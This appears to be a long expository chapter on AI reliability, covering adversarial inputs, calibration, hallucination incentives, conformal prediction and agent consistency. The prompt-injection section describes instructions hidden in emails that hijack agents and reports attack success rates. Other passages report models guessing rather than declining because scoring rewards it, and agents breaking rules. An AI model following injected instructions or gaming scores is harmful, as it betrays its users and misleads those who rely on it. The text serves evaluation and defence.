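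Large pretrained models rely less on many known shortcuts, but they have their own. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model pretrained on about 300 million images. It was far more accurate on distorted pictures, but its copies still differed in accuracy much more on these than on ordinary pictures. In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass. Models trained only on ImageNet were much less affected, partly because the researchers had chosen the backgrounds to mislead CLIP. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the problem.

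Newer systems can still score well on medical benchmarks without using the skill being tested. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 study, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested leading models, including GPT-5, on questions about medical images with the images removed. The models often still chose the right answer, presumably from clues in the wording or from how common each diagnosis is. Their scores were therefore poor evidence that they could read a scan.

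### Inputs designed to cause failure

An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make a model fail. The harm from ordinary distribution shift depends on how often unusual cases turn up. An attacker looks for the rare input that works and then uses it as often as possible, so the average error rate says little about the danger. What matters is the worst case among the changes the attacker can make:

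R_adv(f) = E_P[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ

Here Δ is the set of possible changes, such as alterations to an image too slight for a person to notice. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached a record accuracy of about 74% under attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which the best models score over 99% when the images are unaltered. They also measured how robustness grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

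Prompt injection is the version of this problem that most concerns developers of AI agents. An attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries it out as if its user had given it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

Attackers' success rates have fallen quickly on a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan collected from participants in its public competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, puts it at 1.0%, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable,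 because they tested with slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards.

Tests in which an agent operates a computer through its screen show a similar improvement. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a later test of this type, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

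Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker that practises on the test scenarios. In coding tasks, its newest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, the same model had a failure rate of 0.3% within 15 attempts. A safeguard that screens what the agent reads cut the automated attacker's success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. These conditions favour the automated attacker, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and each attempt increases the chance of detection.

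In every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in that test, the model that followed the hidden instructions was the older Claude Opus 4.8. Software that screens for dangerous hacking requests had diverted about 64% of requests to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, although the diverted requests may have contained the more potent attacks. The results also suggest that a safeguard against one danger can expose a system to another, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

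More training data of the right kind has helped models resist attacks. OpenAI attributes its progress to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker generates attacks and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. Greater general capability helps less reliably. In coding tasks, the newest attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, but in only 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5, a lower-tier model of the same generation. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5.

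### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, the models did badly even though nobody attacked them and the test data came from the same source as the training data. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and collected almost 13,000 variables on each by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. They scored the predictions on families whose results they had held back:

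R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the true outcome for family i, ŷ_i is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes.

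A standard result in statistics explains why a better model may not help. Let Y be the outcome, X everything on record about a family, and f the model:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The last term is the model's own error, the gap between its predictions and the best predictions possible from the same records. More examples and better methods can shrink it towards zero. The term before it, E[Var(Y | X)], is the variation in outcomes among families with identical records. If two children from such families end up with different grades because one found a good teacher at 13, no function of X can separate them. That would take new information, which doesn't yet exist when the children are nine.

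The challenge's results don't show how much of the error was irreducible. Four thousand families is a small training set, and Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the families for a 2024 study, argue that both kinds of error contribute. Larger datasets can help with some outcomes. In another 2024 study, Germans Savcisens and colleagues used Danish national records on millions of people to predict early death better than simpler methods could. But in the challenge, modern methods using 13,000 variables improved so little on predictions from four variables that a larger model alone seems unlikely to help much in predicting eviction or grades.

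Accuracy seems to be similarly limited in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online, with no particular expertise, to predict from short descriptions whether 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They were right about 62% of the time on average, and groups of 20 were right 67% of the time by majority vote. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time.

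Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made such results part of a general objection in *Against Predictive Optimization*, first published in 2023. They use the term for systems that predict people's futures with machine learning and make decisions about them based on those predictions, as in bail, child welfare and hiring. Low accuracy is one of their seven criticisms. Another is that the data often record a substitute for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. They also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show which action would help. For example, someone likely to miss a court date might need a reminder more than detention. In New York, Alissa Fishbane and colleagues found in 2020 that text messages reduced missed court dates by 21%.

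Defenders of these tools reply that judges and caseworkers also have to predict, and may do it worse. Considerable evidence supports them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of expert judgement with formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly better in 63 and the experts in 8. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm for New York bail decisions could cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to 25% without jailing more people. That figure is less certain because they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, but an advantage for the algorithm is consistent with the older research.

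Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues also challenged Dressel and Farid's comparison in 2020. Participants in the original study learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do promptly. Lin's team found that people generally did worse than the algorithms without that feedback, or when the descriptions contained more detail. The human baseline for these decisions is therefore low enough that a mediocre model may beat it. This is a better reply to the criticism about accuracy than to the one about choosing the right action, since a court can send everyone a reminder without predicting anything.

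If a complicated model gains so little, a simple one may be preferable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose whole reasoning a person can follow, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it were always right, the model would be unnecessary. Rudin's example for reoffending is a list of three rules that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but a defendant could check its rules by hand and spot a wrong entry in the criminal record. Rudin also argues that underspecification can help, because where many different models fit the data equally well, one of them is likely to be simple.

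The main reply is that accuracy matters more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody knows, and argued that careful testing is what justifies their use. Interpretability may not even help people catch errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had more information to take in. London's argument is weak for bail decisions, where the simple rules are almost as accurate as complex models. It is much stronger for reading X-rays, where complex networks are more accurate, but only if someone has measured that advantage in the hospital that will use them.

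## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A system that fails often but flags its failures can be safer than one that fails rarely without warning. Suppose one model misreads 50 of 1,000 scans but marks 150 scans as doubtful, including 48 of the 50. If a radiologist reads the doubtful scans correctly, 2 errors get through. A second model misreads only 10 scans but marks none as doubtful, so all 10 errors get through. The first model is safer only if somebody has time for the 150 extra readings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same preference in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers often design systems to enter a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

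### Measuring confidence

Most classifiers output a probability with each label, and a language model can give a percentage if asked. Let c_i be the confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the system is right. To measure it, a tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence (80% to 90%, 90% to 100% and so on). For each bin b, which holds n_b answers, the tester compares the average confidence c̄_b with the share of right answers ȳ_b. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

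ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

*Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A forecaster who believes an answer has probability p of being right gets the best expected Brier score by reporting exactly p.

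A model that reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 cases and is right on 900 of them has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. But because its confidence is the same for every case, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A reviewer with time to check 200 cases can't use the confidence scores to choose which ones, and will find about 20 of the 100 errors.

A second model is also right on 900 of 1,000 cases, but it assigns 99% confidence to 800 of them and 54% to the other 200. It too is perfectly calibrated, with 8 errors in the first group and 92 in the second. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its Brier score is 0.058. A reviewer who checks the 200 low-confidence cases will find 92 of the 100 errors.

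Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model reports 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong, its numbers are misleading but its discrimination is perfect, and an engineer with some labelled cases can convert them to accurate probabilities. If a model reports 90% every time, no conversion can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration still matters for deciding how much to review, because the rule that a case deserves a check when its chance of error exceeds c/L requires an accurate probability.

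### Why language models guess

A language model's invented answers usually read just like its true ones, so the text doesn't warn the user. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offered a statistical explanation for these invented answers. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, they prove, a model that imitated it well would produce some false ones. The proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, if a tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

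err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false birthdays.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

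err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. A well-calibrated model will then get at least about 19% of such questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect that many others remain unseen, and facts that appear once in the training data similarly indicate how many are missing from it.

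The bound fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. It fits less well with the fact that models have often invented references to books and articles, since real references usually appear in more than one text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database.

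OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model can decline to answer, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. It attributes models' tendency to guess instead partly to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, and so end up favouring the versions that guess.

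The proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, what a mistake will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

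p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. This is the same calculation as the rule for reviews. Compared with a right answer, declining costs 1 point and a mistake costs 4, so declining pays when the chance of a mistake is above a quarter.

Two older OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. The researchers ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

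| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.46 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, although it made almost four times as many mistakes.

In February 2026 the team gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this time telling them how answers would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

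### Objections to the explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) directly disputes the view that incentives lead language models to make unsupported claims, and attributes the problem to their architecture instead. It argues that a model must always produce a next word and has no mechanism for detecting when nothing supports what it is writing, and that training it to decline to answer would only teach it another pattern of words.

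GPT-5-mini's results count against the strong form of this claim. When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers, the model declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. That implies it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered before, so its earlier refusals had been a fairly good guide to which questions it would get wrong. A weaker form of the claim is harder to dismiss, because a model that learns from examples when to decline may not do so reliably on questions unlike those examples.

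A model may invent an answer because it lacks the fact or because its training rewarded answering. The 2025 analysis names both causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally ignorant in both cases, but the honest response differs. The distinction between the causes matters because changing how answers are scored can correct a bad incentive but can't supply a missing fact.

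Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. This is a serious limitation for high-stakes work, because a model that avoids guessing on tests with a stated penalty for wrong answers might still guess when a nurse asks about a dose.

### Factuality scores and invented court cases

Some newer benchmarks penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Live in the Future, a technology site, lists results for models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that out of 100 questions it got 57 right, got about 37 wrong and declined only about 6. The hallucination rate was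 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. All three developers have since released newer models, but the differences between these models from the same period suggest that how often a model declines depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and that a judge from the same family as the model being tested may make the same mistakes. In the SimpleQA experiments, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, though the risk is smaller there because the grader had a reference answer to compare with.

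Courts provide some evidence from real use. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The total was 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

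The quarterly number of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major. Late reporting may explain part of the decline. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held in December 2025. If older cases keep turning up, the counts for the latest quarters will rise too. No one knows how many filings involved AI, so the count can't give an error rate.

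Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer. They are the least able to recognise a false citation, but professionals have missed false citations too. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used invented case law in *Payne v. The State*, a Georgia case from May 2026. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back.

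Connecting a model to a library of real cases reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The database also records false quotations from real cases and misdescriptions of their rulings. Searching for the case name won't reveal these errors, so someone has to read the ruling.

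### When to decline

An organisation can turn confidence into a decision by setting a threshold and passing every case below it to a person. The share of cases the system keeps is its coverage, and its risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the results gives a risk-coverage curve. Here is what it might look like for a model that makes 75 errors in 1,000 cases:

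| Coverage | Cases the system decides | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

A hospital that could tolerate a 2.5% error rate would let this model decide 800 cases and give the other 200 to its doctors. The curve is flat for the model that reports 90% confidence on every case, because it would be wrong on about 10% of the cases it kept, however few those were.

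Kalai and colleagues measured two points on such a curve. They had each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and decline if they disagreed. With no stated penalty, this reduced the share of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered from 99% to 70%, and the error rate among those answers from about 28% to about 13%. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 71% to 61%, because some of the withheld answers were right. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and a 13% error rate would still be far too high for most serious uses.

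### Conformal prediction

A risk-coverage curve describes past cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a mathematical guarantee about the next case. It gives a set of answers rather than a single one, and the set is large when the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to give each patient a set of possible diagnoses that includes the correct one at least 90% of the time. It takes 999 past cases that the model didn't train on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis, so worse predictions get higher scores. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 900th as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure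 20% and everything else less than 10%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital might act on the model's diagnosis when the set contains only one, and send all other patients to a specialist.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 999 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. In general, for a tolerated miss rate α and n past cases, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

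P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model's sets may be too large to be useful. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues adapted the idea to decide when a language model should decline to answer.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a common group, for whom the set contains the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, and 10% belong to a rare group, for whom it does so only 45% of the time:

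0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90

The hospital has exactly the 90% coverage it asked for. Among 1,000 patients, the set omits the right diagnosis for 45 of the 900 in the common group and 55 of the 100 in the rare one, so a patient in the rare group is 11 times as likely to be missed. Coverage can also differ between large and small sets, so 90% coverage overall doesn't mean that 90% of the one-member sets are right.

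The hospital can correct this by computing a separate cut-off for each group, if it knows in advance which groups matter and has enough labelled cases from each. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual patient and still give sets small enough to be useful.

Conformal prediction is also impractical for very low miss rates. To exclude any answer at a target miss rate of α, it needs at least 1/α − 1 past cases, which is 9 for a rate of 10%, 999 for 0.1% and about a billion for 10⁻⁹. It therefore doesn't avoid the limits on testing. And if the new patients differ from the old ones, the argument about ranks that supports its guarantee no longer applies.

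### Inputs unlike anything in training

A system could in principle detect such patients and set them aside. The National Academies call this competence modelling, and give the example of an X-ray showing a disease that was not in the model's training data. An ordinary classifier does this badly because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the diseases it was trained on, even when the patient has none of them, and it may well give one of them 99%.

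Engineers therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar images. A common type records how the network represents each training image internally, as a long list of numbers, and flags a new image if its list is far from all of these. Another type estimates how probable an image is, given the training images, and flags the improbable ones. This second type can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles.

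Testers can easily measure how often a detector of unfamiliar images raises false alarms, because they have plenty of familiar images. Measuring how often it misses unfamiliar ones is harder, because testers can collect only the kinds they have thought of. A detector that catches 98% of X-rays showing the wrong body part may catch none showing a new lung disease.

The detector also depends on the same uncheckable assumption as the model, that the training data include every variation that matters. If all the training X-rays come from adults, the network may never learn to represent the features that distinguish a child's bones, and the detector can then fail to flag a child's X-ray as unfamiliar. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, although detection is possible under narrower conditions.

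The National Academies want systems to keep learning after release, in an "outer loop" that detects novelties, collects data on them and retrains the model. This is sound engineering, but it does little to protect the first patients with a new disease. Confidence scores are also a poor safeguard for these patients, because language models are especially badly calibrated on rare topics and unfamiliar inputs, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

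### What training does to stated confidence

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns internally to an answer or the percentage it gives when asked, and further training can affect the two differently. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but clearly less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards or penalises its outputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which developers reduce hallucination but make calibration somewhat worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala makes the stronger claim that such training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as much as a mistake.

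The evidence is mixed on how training on human preferences affects the confidence that models state as percentages. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained this way often stated percentages that were better calibrated than their internal probabilities. But in 2024 Jixuan Leng and colleagues showed that the reward models used in this training, which predict what people will prefer, tend to give higher scores to confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right. Preference training can therefore encourage a model to understate its doubts even when it is able to express them.

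Training a model to reason at length before answering seems to improve its calibration but make it worse at declining questions it should not answer. In 2025, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training, on six sets of questions, and reported better calibration for the reasoning models in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models decline questions that are unanswerable, vague or based on a false premise, and found that training for reasoning made models worse at this, by 24% on average. These results can both hold, because a model may judge its chances well on questions that have an answer and still fail to notice when a question has none. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) links this failure to rewards, citing work in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made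 models more likely to make up software tools.

If the training reward is at fault, a better one should help, and there is direct evidence that it does. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas the usual reward for correctness alone made calibration worse. *I-CALM* (2026) has the same aim but avoids retraining, instead offering the model incentives to decline to answer when its confidence is low.

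On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% at a time when none had reached 30% accuracy, which means the models were usually wrong but almost always confident. Kalai and colleagues also warn against treating a low calibration error as proof of honesty, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero. For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues name the ability to predict failure as one of the two areas most in need of research. Since each round of training can change how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence, an organisation that uses such numbers to decide which cases to review has to measure calibration again, on its own cases, whenever the developer updates the model.

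## AI agents: repeated runs, long tasks and irreversible actions

An AI agent's success rate doesn't measure much of what matters to the people who depend on it. The agent may handle a request correctly one day and fail on the same request the next. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil many later steps, and some wrong actions take effect before anyone reviews them.

### Two agents with the same success rate

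Suppose two customer-service agents each succeed on 90% of runs. Agent A always handles the same 90% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing each time it tries any request. Agent A is perfectly consistent, meaning that it gets the same result every time it repeats a task under the same conditions.

Researchers capture the difference with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If p_t is the chance of success on task t, then

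pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_t)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of (p_t)^k

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, add a score for consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p_t − 1)²

A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. For eight runs of a randomly chosen request, the two agents compare as follows:

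| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Eight successes in a row (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Like the vision model that fails only in fog, agent A fails on particular requests, so an airline can learn which ones not to give it. When agent B fails, a second attempt usually works, so B is the better choice where somebody can check each result and undo a bad one, as programmers do when they test new code. Consistency helps only when the same task comes up again. Both agents have a 43% chance of getting all of eight different, randomly drawn requests right.

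Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

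### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer-service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

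Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the agent received, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check.

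These tests produce twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, lists the scores. The last column of this table is for the agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0%.

| Dimension | Measure | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
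| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 |
| | Same cost and time | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| | Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
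| | Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 | 0.88 |

An outcome consistency of 0.85 over five runs per task means that roughly 16% to 23% of tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Five runs also tend to overstate the consistency of an unpredictable agent, because so few runs can agree by chance. Agent B, whose true score is 0.64, would average about 0.71 in this test.

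Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more between runs.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet oddly, many did worse when the same request was reworded. Even the agent with the best overall reliability lost 16% of its accuracy when requests were reworded. The effect was stronger on GAIA than in the airline booking system, which offers fewer ways to go wrong. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the first misunderstanding.

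Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were clearly better at estimating how often they succeed overall (calibration). Their ability to pick out the tasks they will fail (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent's discrimination was barely better than guessing.

Safety improved too. The weakest agent broke a rule in about a third of tasks, and the most accurate one in about 1%. The most common violation on τ-bench was a charge or refund of the wrong amount. At an airline with 10,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would still mean about 100 violations daily. For ten of the 15 agents, the average severity of violations was medium or worse. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could make an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of cases look acceptable.

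### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability improved only slightly over two years in which their accuracy rose rapidly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

But the two scales aren't comparable. Many weak agents were already near the maximum for robustness, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. A fall in rule-breaking from a third of tasks to a hundredth is a large improvement. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The evidence for a lack of progress is strongest for discrimination, and for open-ended tasks generally.

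An agent that nearly always fails gets a high score for outcome consistency. The least accurate of the 15 agents, which succeeded on only 17% of tasks, has the fifth-highest score. Buyers therefore need to read the consistency score together with accuracy.

Greater capability can make agents consistent on some tasks, but a higher success rate doesn't show how much damage the remaining failures do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they call the argument that capability will bring reliability "practically vacuous" when accuracy is less than perfect. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, developers keep writing harder ones, and two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B do. This reply is sound for an agent with 80% accuracy but weaker for easy tasks, where accuracy can be very high.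 At 99.9% accuracy, even an agent that fails entirely at random has a 99.2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one program per benchmark to connect the models to their tools. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The team also turned off the randomness in how models pick words where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

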